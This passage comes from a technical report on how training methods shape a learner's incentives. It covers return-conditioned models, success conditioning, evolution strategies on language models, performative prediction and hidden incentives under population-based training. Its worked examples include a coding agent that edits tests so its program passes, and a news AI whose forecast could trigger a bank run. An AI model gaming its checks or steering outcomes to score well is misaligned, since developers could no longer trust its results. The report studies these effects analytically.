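Paster and colleagues tested this on a gambling task with different payoffs, where one of the gambles could also pay 1, so even a request for 1 produced some gambling. The best average with ordinary return-conditioning was −0.02, while ESPER reached the maximum of 1.0. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where the maximum was also 1.0, ordinary return-conditioning scored 0.57 and ESPER 0.81. Conservative Q-learning, a good temporal-difference method, scored 1.0 on the gambling task and 0.70 on 2048, so ESPER beat it only on the harder task. Increasing the data from 5% to 100% of five million steps made no difference to ordinary return-conditioning on 2048. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and the contest between its networks can be sensitive to settings.

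### Good runs that nobody recorded

Even without luck, the other limit remains, because somebody must have recorded a run with the requested return. In the earlier example of the vague question, one set of records might show the program either answering at once, and being right 20% of the time, or asking what the user meant and then always bungling the answer. Another set might contain conversations that began with a clear question, which the program usually answered correctly.

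The best plan is to ask for clarification and then answer well, but no single run contains both steps. A model given a vague question and a request for a score of 1 will answer at once, because in the records that is the only response to a vague question that ever led to a 1. Temporal-difference learning can combine the two sets of runs, since it learns that clear questions are valuable and passes that value back to asking for clarification. Researchers call this *stitching*, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioning can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data.

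Long tasks make good runs rare even when the environment has no randomness. In one example, the number of runs needed to learn the right first move grows roughly as 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps, so a 20-step task would need about ten billion runs. A similar problem appeared in a simulation where a moving point earned reward in a central goal area but lost it in a surrounding ring. The recorded random walks spent more time in the ring than at the goal, so almost none had a positive total, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive total.

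Temporal-difference methods beat return-conditioning on most of the standard benchmark datasets tested, especially in mazes that required stitching. Decision Transformer did better on a task with only 25 human demonstrations, which were good but imperfect. These are probably the best conditions for the method, because there are good runs to imitate and too little data to estimate values reliably.

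A network can sometimes achieve a higher return than any in its records. Decision Transformer did this on the Atari game Seaquest when Chen and colleagues requested more than the highest return in the data. But this depends on how the network happens to generalise. In the gamble example, a request for 3 matches no record, and the data don't determine the response.

### Imitating success is a cautious way to improve

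In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) identifies the policy that requesting a high return produces instead of the best one, for tasks that end in success or failure. He treats a model told to succeed as equivalent to a model trained only on successful runs, since both act as the recorded policy did when it went on to succeed. This connects Decision Transformer to the filtered training described earlier, which Russo calls a core part of how developers now train language models. Such training includes STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning when the answer was right, and a stage in the training of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

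The formula behind it is Bayes' rule:

new probability of an action = old probability × (chance of success after that action / overall chance of success)

Suppose graders approve B 70% of the time and A 30% of the time. If B has probability p = 0.2, the approval rate is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. Requesting approval raises the probability of B to 0.2 × 0.7/0.38, or about 0.37. The approval rate then rises to about 0.45, still far below the 0.70 that always replying B would achieve.

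Russo proves that the relative gain depends on how much the chance of success varies between the actions the old policy would take. For a single decision, the gain is the standard deviation of that chance divided by its mean, all squared. In this example, it is (0.16/0.38)², or about 18%, which matches the rise from 0.38 to 0.45. If the two replies had approval rates of 50.5% and 49.5% and the program gave each half the time, success would rise only from 50% to 50.005%. In tasks with many steps, the gain is at least as large as this formula gives. So exact conditioning on true success never makes the policy worse, but when it fails, it typically leaves the policy almost unchanged.

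This is consistent with the gamble if success there means getting a 5. Requesting 5 raises the chance of a 5 from 5% in the records to 10%, even though it lowers the average return from −1.5 to −4. Russo warns that defining success as a return above some threshold can increase the improvement but risks aiming for the wrong goal.

A developer can avoid the mismatch by assigning the success label at random, with a probability that rises linearly with the return. A return of 5 would always get the label, a return of 1 would get it 60% of the time, and a return of −5 would never get it. The safe action then succeeds 60% of the time and the gamble 10%. A model told to succeed chooses the safe action six times out of seven, for an average return of about 0.29. This is still below the safe action's return of 1, but the method again improves the quantity the developer cares about.

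### Repeated rounds bring selection back

One round gives a limited improvement, but a developer can run more. In each round, the two-reply program always gets a request for approval, and the developer records its new replies, has them graded and retrains it on them. The odds of B against A grow by a factor of 0.7/0.3 each time, so the probability of B rises from 0.20 to 0.37, 0.58, 0.76, 0.88 and 0.95 over five rounds. Although each round is supervised learning, the sequence looks very much like reinforcement learning.

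Upside-down reinforcement learning included such a loop from the start. Srivastava and colleagues' agent begins with random actions, trains on its records, acts on new commands and adds the results to the records, keeping only the best runs. The return requested in each new command lies between the average of the very best runs and one standard deviation above it. The researchers note that, as a side effect, the trained agent may no longer obey requests for low returns, because it saw examples of them only at the beginning.

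If an agent in this loop is asked for a return of 10 and earns 3, the software relabels the run as an example of earning 3, so missing the target brings no penalty. The preference for high returns comes entirely from how the requested returns are chosen. Kumar and colleagues show this by splitting the problem of finding a better policy into two parts. The first imitates past behaviour given its return and doesn't favour high returns over low ones. The second chooses which returns to request, and gives a return Z extra weight in proportion to e^(Z/β), where β controls how strongly to favour high returns.

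When a return-conditioned model is trained on a fixed dataset, no update makes an action more likely because it scored well. But someone still has to score the data, and those scores determine what the model does when a user requests a high one. If developers repeat the scoring and training and keep requesting high scores, reward again selects the behaviour, even if the training code contains only a supervised loss.

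### What the model has an incentive to do

A model trained on a fixed dataset can't affect the records or their scores during training. Even if it could raise its score at run time by deceiving the grader, no update would reinforce the deception, so success wouldn't make it more common. This removes one way that training can teach a system to influence its own score, though retraining on new behaviour can bring it back.

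But the model can still imitate whatever produced high numbers in the records. Chen and colleagues warn that, because their model acts on the return the user requests, people with bad intentions could design rewards that lead to unintended behaviour. This can also happen without bad intentions if some of the recorded high scores were undeserved.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 runs by a coding agent. In 10 of them the agent edited the tests so that its program would pass. The other 990 were honest attempts, of which 99 passed. Tampering occurred in only 1% of the runs but accounts for 10 of the 109 passes, so a model that learns these records exactly will tamper about 9% of the time when a user requests a pass. If the problems were harder and only one of the 990 honest attempts passed, the figure would be 10 out of 11, or 91%. The model is reproducing the share of passing runs that involved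 tampering, which doesn't require it to understand that tampering raises the score or to prefer high scores.

Requesting an unusually high score makes this worse, for the same reason that requesting 5 produced the gamble. If honest work never scored above 80 and tampering scored 100, a user who requests 100 is requesting tampering.

Repeated rounds of training add the selection pressure that was missing on fixed data. If the developer retrains the coding agent on its own new runs and requests a pass each time, and one in ten honest attempts keeps passing, the share of runs with tampering grows from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%.

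## Evolutionary fitness: selection among whole variants

When a developer keeps retraining the two-reply program on its own approved replies, the odds of B against A grow by the same factor each round. The same arithmetic describes natural selection in a population of organisms. But selection changes how common each variant is, and it can do so without changing any individual.

### Fitness as a count and as a score

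Biologists usually define a variant's fitness as the expected number of offspring its members leave, because luck plays a large part in how many any one animal has. Fitness is therefore much like a value in reinforcement learning, which is an expected return, and one animal's actual number of offspring is like a single return.

Suppose a fifth of a population are B-types, which leave two offspring each, and the rest are A-types, which leave one. Offspring take after their parents, and the parents then die. In a population of 1,000, the 200 Bs leave 400 offspring and the 800 As leave 800, so the B share rises from one fifth to one third. In general,

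new share = old share × (fitness of the type / average fitness)

Average fitness here is 1.2, so B's share in the next generation is 0.2 × 2/1.2, or one third. Over the following three generations it rises to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. If fitness is replaced by the chance of success, the same calculation is Russo's formula for a model conditioned on success.

Individuals don't have to detect their own fitness, so an oak tree has it in the same sense as a rabbit does.

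Fitness and reward respond differently to multiplying by a constant and adding one. Doubling the two types' offspring to four and two would change the shares exactly as before, but adding 100 to each, for 102 and 101, would raise the B share only from 0.2 to about 0.202. In REINFORCE, doubling the rewards doubles the average update, and adding 100 to both rewards leaves it unchanged.

An evolutionary algorithm computes a score for each variant, and the software copies the best variants with small random changes and deletes the others. Only the software that does the copying has to use the score.

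Barto and Dietterich class evolution and reinforcement learning as *selectional* processes, which try alternatives and favour the better ones, in contrast to *instructional* processes such as supervised learning. They add that the variation can be "blind" without being random, as long as it includes attempts whose consequences nobody could have worked out beforehand. Evolution selects among whole variants, whereas the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE selects among single outputs.

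### The replicator equation

When births and deaths happen continuously, the generation-by-generation rule turns into the *replicator equation*:

dx/dt = x × (f − average f)

Here x is a type's share of the population and f is its fitness, now measured as a growth rate. A type spreads if its fitness is above the population average, which plays the same role as a baseline in REINFORCE. If A has a fitness of 0, B has a fitness of 1 and B's share is 0.2, the average fitness is 0.2 and B's share grows at a rate of 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16.

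A single learner can follow this equation too. The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved this in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997) for players in a game who use a rule that John Cross proposed in 1973. Under this rule, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and after a reward r, the probability of the chosen option moves a fraction r of the way towards 1 while the other probabilities shrink in proportion. In the two-reply program, sampling B would raise p by 0.8 and sampling A would leave it unchanged, so the average change would be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

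If every step is very small, the learner's probabilities stay close to the path of the replicator equation over any fixed stretch of time. They can diverge in the long run, because B always reaches fixation under the replicator equation here, whereas a learner whose graders sometimes approve A can settle permanently on A, as in Williams's random walk between two barriers.

The result doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning in general. Ordinary REINFORCE adjusts z and lets the logistic function (or its version for many replies, the *softmax*) convert it into probabilities. With rewards of 1 and 0, z rises at an average rate of p(1 − p), and p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as z, so

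dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

At p = 0.2, the probability of B grows at a rate of 0.0256 under REINFORCE, compared with 0.16 under the replicator equation. The gap is far larger for rare replies. Starting from p = 0.001, the replicator equation takes 6.9 units of time to bring B to one half, and REINFORCE takes about 1,013. Describing reinforcement learning as just natural selection on behaviours is therefore accurate for Cross's rule but misleading for the method that most developers use.

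### Adding noise to parameters

*Evolution strategies* (ES) are evolutionary algorithms for lists of numbers such as the parameters of a neural network. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) describe in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, the software makes many copies of a policy and adds random noise to each copy's parameters. In the two-reply case, a copy gets the parameter z + σε, where ε comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. Each copy then runs a whole episode and gets a total score F. Finally, the software moves the original parameter and throws the copies away:

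change in z = α × average of (F × ε) / σ

Two copies use ε = 1 and ε = −1, with σ = 0.1. Each copy's score F is its expected reward, which is its probability of giving B. The copy with ε = 1 is at z = −1.29 and scores 0.2165, and the copy with ε = −1 is at z = −1.49 and scores 0.1845. The average of F × ε is 0.016, and dividing by σ gives a step of 0.16.

This equals the average REINFORCE update because both methods estimate the slope of expected reward. REINFORCE uses the variation in the program's randomly chosen replies, while ES makes random changes to the program itself. With random perturbations, the expected step approaches 0.16 as σ shrinks.

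Since the variation comes from the parameters, the copies don't have to behave randomly. Suppose each copy always gives its more probable reply, so that it answers B only if its parameter is above 0. A tiny change to z then has no effect on the score, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. But with σ = 1, about 8% of the copies have parameters above 0 and score 1, and the average step is about 0.15. Salimans and colleagues describe this as blurring the objective, which replaces the sudden jump in score at 0 with a gradual rise.

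The word "selection" fits ES only loosely, because no copy survives to the next round. Salimans and colleagues use "fitness" and "return" for the same score. Both words are reasonable, because the score is the return from a copy's episode and the update uses it as the fitness of a complete parameter setting.

### Beyond the average step

The methods differ even when their average steps are equal, because ES doesn't identify which action in an episode led to the score. In the example of the vague question, copies that ask for clarification more often tend to score higher, so the parameters move towards asking. Unlike a critic, ES doesn't use the fact that asking came before the right answer.

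Ignoring the timing of rewards has advantages when they arrive late. Salimans and colleagues trained Pong agents that chose an action every one, two, three or four frames, and the learning curves looked very similar. Across 51 Atari games, ES did better than a published actor-critic method on 23 and worse on 28, using about three times as much game data but a similar amount of computation. ES is also easy to spread over many machines, because they have to exchange only scores and random seeds. A simulated humanoid that took 11 hours to learn to walk on one 18-core machine took 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

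Scoring a whole variant also makes it simple to reward how well several outputs fit together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES because its score depends on both a model's answer to a question and its separate answer about whether it knows. The paper argues that ordinary gradient training can't optimize this score because it treats the two answers as independent examples. That is true of a supervised loss on each answer, but REINFORCE could treat the pair as one episode and apply the joint score to both.

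ES can also be much noisier than REINFORCE. If every copy in the two-reply example gives just one reply, with σ = 0.1 and a baseline of 0.2, a single ES estimate has a standard deviation of about 4, compared with 0.24 for REINFORCE, because dividing by σ amplifies the randomness in a single grade. ES compares better on longer tasks. Salimans and colleagues argue that when individual actions have little correlation with the return, the variance of REINFORCE grows almost in proportion to the number of actions, because each one adds randomness. ES draws its noise once per episode, so this part of its variance doesn't grow with length. A critic or a discount can reduce the problem for REINFORCE but may introduce bias.

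ES gradient estimates get noisier as the number of parameters grows. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives a variance factor of mn + 1 for a matrix with m rows and n columns. When the score changes almost linearly with the parameters, the variance of one copy's estimate is this factor times the squared length of the true gradient. The factor is 2 for a single parameter and almost 17 million for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a plausible size in a language model. For a matrix of that size, averaging over 30 copies would still leave a random error about 750 times as long as the true gradient.

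Another difference appears when σ isn't tiny. ES maximises the average score of the perturbed copies, so settings whose neighbours also score well have an advantage. Suppose one setting scores 1.0 but its neighbours average 0.5, while another scores 0.9 and its neighbours average 0.85. The second ranks higher under ES, although the first scores higher on its own. Joel Lehman and colleagues tested this in 2018 on a network with nearly 167,000 parameters, comparing ES with a method that estimates the slope at a single point. The networks that ES found were more robust to parameter changes, according to *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025). This effect fades as σ approaches zero, which is also when the average ES step matches that of REINFORCE.

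### Evolution strategies on language models

Qiu and colleagues used ES to train all the parameters of seven models, each with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, using a population of only 30. The ratio of 750 to 1 for one matrix would make ES seem unworkable at this scale. The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. On average, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points over the untrained models, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO.

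In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with Qiu and colleagues' ES code and a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) tested a newer model on four tasks and found that ES matched or beat GRPO on each, provided it ran long enough. The table shows the Countdown results.

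| Study | Model | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 78.6% | 74.5% |

For the Llama model, the two ES figures are nearly the same, but the GRPO figures differ by 23 points. Abdi and colleagues report the best accuracy reached during training, which makes both methods look better, but ES's original lead still seems to be due in large part to a weak GRPO baseline. They summarize ES as coming within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, although the gap on Llama is 22 points. It is still remarkable that ES is competitive.

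Hoy and colleagues offer an explanation. Most directions in a large model's parameter space hardly affect the task, so the noise in them does little harm there and simply accumulates, like a random walk. They predict that the squared distance from the original parameters grows as

α² × d × T / N

where d is the number of parameters, T the number of steps and N the population. For about four billion parameters, 100 steps, a population of 30 and their learning rate of 0.00075, this gives a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.28. After 400 steps it gives 173, and they measured 173.00. GRPO moved the same model by 1.00 and 1.84. So nearly all of the movement under ES was noise, with a small useful part inside it.

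Researchers disagree about how the noise affects other abilities. When Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with ES, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by about 10% from its best level, even after Countdown performance had stopped improving. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. In Hoy and colleagues' sequence of four tasks, ES lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it to 78.3%. But ES raised the score on an instruction-following test by 2.2 points, while GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

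Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found no general forgetting, although ES moved their models' parameters more than 40 times as far as GRPO did. They could reset most of the smaller parameter changes to zero with little effect on the trained task. They attribute the forgetting in earlier studies to overfitting on a small training set. Both studies that found forgetting used only 200 examples per task, which fits this explanation, but Ba, Zheng and colleagues didn't isolate training-set size as the cause.

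Ba and colleagues also found that GRPO and ES differed on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. GRPO gained more at k = 1, and ES did better at k = 16 and 32. A three-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 78.6% at k = 32 before training, 77.0% after GRPO and 80.4% after ES. Their results include an exception to the claim that ES also improves single answers, a seven-billion-parameter model that slipped from 60.1% to 59.6%.

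In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in models of up to 32 billion parameters, with ES usually overtaking reinforcement learning from about k = 2. They work in the same laboratory as Qiu, so Ba and colleagues' results are the more independent evidence. Hayes and colleagues attribute the wider range to ES's tendency to find robust regions of parameter space.

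The scoring procedure may also contribute. In Qiu and colleagues' software, which Hayes and colleagues also used, each copy always picks its most probable token. In a two-reply program scored this way with σ = 0.5, nearly every copy answers B once z reaches 1.5. Nearly all the scores are then equal, so learning almost stops when B's probability is about 0.82. REINFORCE would keep raising that probability towards 1.

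Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES is less prone to exploiting a faulty reward. They rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer. With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, but ES never did. They suggest that parameters near those that produce an isolated trick rarely score well. This is plausible for fragile tricks, but the evidence comes from one task with four runs per setting, and ES would not select against a trick that works just as well after a small change to the parameters.

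### Populations of a million

A larger population averages away more of the noise, but perturbing every parameter separately for every copy requires a lot of memory traffic. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, build each perturbation from two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix then needs as few as 8,192 random numbers per copy, rather than 16.8 million. According to *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, an analysis of this method, the shortcut increases the variance by only about 0.1% at that size.

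With the same hardware and running time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35% on Countdown using their method and 23% using GRPO. Their method also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 13% to 30%. Ba and colleagues found that larger models need smaller populations. In their tests, 16 copies did almost as well as 64 for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not for one with 0.5 billion.

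Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies. It reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, slightly better than the 3.58 of a comparable network trained with gradients, but training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. Fitness in this experiment came from ordinary next-character prediction. As in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, the software used the right answer only to compute a score. The same cross-entropy can therefore serve as an instructive loss or as a fitness, depending on how the training software uses it.

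### Rewards as products of selection

Fitness and reward can also operate together, at two levels of one system. Animals learn during their lives from experiences like sweetness and pain, and evolution shaped which experiences have that effect. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto modeled this computationally in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They gave a learning agent a candidate reward function, let it learn from those rewards alone for a lifetime, and then measured its fitness. After trying many candidates, they kept the reward function whose agents had the highest average fitness.

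In one of their environments, an agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its fitness was the time it spent not being hungry. Thirst had no direct effect on fitness, yet the best reward function penalised it. An agent rewarded purely for fitness would have to learn from many failed attempts to eat that it needs to drink, while an agent penalised for thirst learns to drink straight away.

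Another environment contained boxes that could hold food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function there also rewarded opening boxes, so the agent already knew how to open them when food appeared. An observer might call opening empty boxes curiosity or play, since it contributes nothing to fitness at the time.

Such rewards help because the agent has a short life and learns imperfectly. If it could work out the best behaviour from the start, no reward function could beat fitness. The outer search rejects reward functions that lower fitness, which guards against misleading intermediate rewards like those in the earlier chess example, but only in the environments it has tried. A taste for sugar that helped when sugar was scarce can persist when it no longer helps. People also cite this mismatch to argue that evolution did not produce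 creatures that pursue fitness. Singh and colleagues' evidence comes from small grids and a limited set of candidate rewards, so it shows that the best reward can differ from fitness, but not how large the difference is in animals.

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman combined evolution and learning in a system with no explicit fitness function. Simulated creatures lived in a world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. They died if they ran out of energy and reproduced if they stored enough. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One rated how good the creature's current situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions and kept learning, with changes in the first network's rating as its reward. Offspring inherited mutated copies of the networks their parents were born with, but nothing their parents had learned.

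Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, and those with learning alone outlasted those with evolution alone. Ackley and Littman also found that, early in a long run, selection preserved the inherited ratings that made food attractive, because creatures with those ratings learned to approach it. Later, creatures approached food from birth, so the ratings made less difference to survival and mutations began to erode them.

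## When the signal depends on the learner's own actions and their consequences

Selection by fitness credits a variant for everything that follows from its behaviour, including changes to its surroundings, whereas a gradient step on a labelled example credits an output only for matching the label. The same score can therefore encourage a learner to change its surroundings under selection but not under supervised training. The simplest case is a forecast that influences the event it predicts.

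### One forecast, two best answers

Suppose a program publishes a forecast θ of the probability that a new shop will survive its first year. Customers and lenders read the forecast, so a higher one helps the shop, and the true chance of survival is 0.3 + 0.6θ. The loss is the squared difference between θ and the outcome, which is 1 if the shop survives and 0 if it closes.

One developer treats this as ordinary supervised learning. They publish a forecast, record what share of such shops survived, and retrain the program to predict that share. Starting from a forecast of 0, the next forecasts are 0.30, 0.48, 0.59 and 0.65, approaching 0.75. At 0.75 the forecast equals the true chance of survival, so retraining no longer changes it. The expected squared error there is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

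Another developer uses the same squared error, with a minus sign, as a reward, and lets the program try out different forecasts. Once we include the forecast's effect on the shop, the expected error is

0.3 − 0.2θ²

The expected error falls as θ rises, so the best forecast is 1, with an expected error of 0.10, even though the true chance is only 0.9. Overstating the chance lowers the expected error because it makes the outcome more predictable.

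The slope of the expected error shows where the two developers part ways. With q for the true chance, it is

2(θ − q) + 0.6 × (1 − 2θ)

The first term is the effect of changing the forecast while the shop's prospects stay the same, and the second is the effect of the forecast on those prospects. Supervised training uses only the first term because it treats the recorded outcomes as fixed. At θ = 0.75 the first term is zero and the second is −0.3, so a learner that gets credit for its influence keeps raising its forecast.

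For both developers, the score varies with the output, the program gets data only on what happens under the forecast it published, and the forecast changes the event. So the answer to three of the four questions from the start of this report is yes in both cases. The cases differ only on the fourth, whether the update credits the output for its later effects, and this difference alone moves the forecast from 0.75 to 1.

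*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of such cases. A prediction is *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it brings about would leave it unchanged, like the forecast of 0.75. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data it would bring about, like the forecast of 1.

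The stable and optimal forecasts can be close. If the true chance were 0.5 + 0.2θ, the stable forecast would be 0.625 and the optimal one about 0.667, and their expected errors would differ by only 0.001. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is suitably curved and the data don't change too much when the model does. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close. Outside those conditions, the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one, as an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows.

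### Why a good scoring rule doesn't solve the problem

A *proper scoring rule*, a standard tool for encouraging honest forecasts, gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. Squared error and cross-entropy both qualify, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. But the guarantee assumes that the forecast can't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

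Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study forecasts that can influence the outcomes they predict. They call a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it. They show that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, some situations have exactly one fixed point but another forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

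In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast, and under the example's formula, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes a run exactly that likely. If the developer retrains the AI only on what happened, it settles at 10% when its first forecast is below 60%, and at 90% when the first forecast is higher. If training also accounts for how the forecast affects the outcome, the best forecast under squared error is 100%, and the run then happens about 95% of the time.

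So retraining without credit removes the incentive to cause a bank run, but the AI can still cause one by accident. Oesterheld and colleagues nevertheless favour methods that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while choosing the forecast. These methods lead to honest forecasts, and the starting point, rather than a preference for predictable outcomes, determines which fixed point they reach.

A better scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no events, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as we like, provided the forecast's influence is bounded. But the reward for accuracy under these rules varies enormously with the probability, which Oesterheld and colleagues compare to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily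 close to honest. For yes-or-no events, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, does find simple rules that remove the incentive, in a model that also includes audits.

### Incentives that training hides or reveals

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that we can't determine a learner's incentives from its loss and update rule alone, because something outside the update rule can also assign credit. The paper defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes, as its makers intended, or bad, as when a news recommender drives away unpredictable readers and becomes more accurate without getting better at its job.

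They separate three things that people often call an incentive:

- An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- It is *revealed* if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is *pursued* if the learner actually does so.

In the shop example, both developers' programs have an incentive to say 1, because doing so would lower the error, but the incentive stays hidden from the program that learns by retraining. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive if the behaviour is too hard to learn. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that training revealed.

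In the supervised test, a learner has no inputs and makes two numerical predictions at each step, with squared error as the loss. The second target is always random, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first target is exactly 0 if the learner's second prediction on the previous step was above 0.5, and otherwise it is random with mean 0. The intended answer is to predict 0 for both.

Suppose the first target's variance is 1 when it is random. Predicting 0 and 0 then gives an average total error of 2 per step. Predicting 0 and just over 0.5 gives an average error of 0 on the first target and 1 + 0.25 on the second, for a total of 1.25. This creates an incentive to predict slightly worse now to make the next step easier. Gradient descent doesn't optimize for this, because its update for the second prediction depends only on the distance from the second target.

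**The prisoner's dilemma test.** Here a reinforcement learner chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the immediate reward and subtracts 1 from the next one. A program that always defects therefore gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the program using REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0. Only the immediate reward counted, so the program should defect. Cooperation is a sign of failure because it means training has rewarded the program for improving its own future circumstances.

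The ordinary learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training* (PBT), a method developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. PBT trains many learners in parallel and compares their performance at regular intervals. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters, and then varies the learning rates at random. PBT thus applies the evolutionary selection described in the previous section to learners that each use an ordinary learning algorithm.

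With PBT, learners often failed both tests, even though the loss and the rewards were unchanged. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. In the supervised test, a learner whose second prediction drifts above 0.5 by chance soon has a lower loss than the others, so PBT copies it. Selection among learners thus credits that prediction for the easier target, which the gradient steps never did.

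A longer time horizon only partly explains the failures, since PBT caused them even when it compared the learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation. A program that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperators tend to be in the better row of the table.

They tested this idea using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. There was no outer selection, and the discount factor was again 0. In 3 of 5 runs, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Repeated defection mostly earns −1/2, which lowers the average for defecting until cooperation looks just as good. Across the full set of experiments, however, cooperation persisted in only 10 of 30 runs, and only when the program started with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting.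 Without that memory, it always learned to defect.

### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click, and its predictions determined which article appeared at the top. Seeing an article on a topic made users more interested in that topic, and users came back more often if the top article interested them. The recommender would therefore change its audience in any case, and the experiment tested whether PBT would increase the change.

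With 20 learners, PBT raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. Users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Since better recommenders might change their users more whichever way they are trained, Krueger and colleagues compared the two methods at the same accuracy. PBT caused less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. But the results depended on some settings, such as users' loyalty changing faster than their interests. The experiment also used a toy audience of ten user types, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be on a real platform.

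They proposed *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its environment easier, a rival gets the benefit. This brought behaviour in the two simple tests close to that of ordinary learners, although with ten learners and selection after every step, up to 20% of choices were still cooperative. Context swapping didn't reduce the shift in the news feed. Krueger and colleagues think the copies had become so different that each needed different recommendations.

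Independent replications of these experiments are hard to find, so the evidence that PBT reveals such incentives still comes mainly from small systems from 2020. But the mechanism is simple enough to be convincing, and it doesn't require PBT. A company that launches ten versions of a recommender, waits a month and keeps the one with the most accurate click predictions performs the same selection by hand.

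### Next-token prediction on fixed text

When a language model learns to predict existing text, its next input is always the real token, whatever it guessed. If a report begins "The committee voted to", the model can't make the rest easier to predict by guessing "adjourn". This training therefore gives the model no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

While processing a token, a model computes internal values that it can also use at later positions. The total loss sums the errors at every position, so the gradient adjusts these early computations to reduce later errors. The update therefore credits earlier computation, but not earlier predictions, for later accuracy.

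Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much this matters. They considered two possibilities. In *pre-caching*, the model computes things that don't help with the current token because they will help with later ones. In *breadcrumbs*, the computation that helps with the current token also happens to help with later ones. To distinguish between these, the researchers trained "myopic" models, blocking the gradient from later errors to earlier computation, and compared them with ordinary models.

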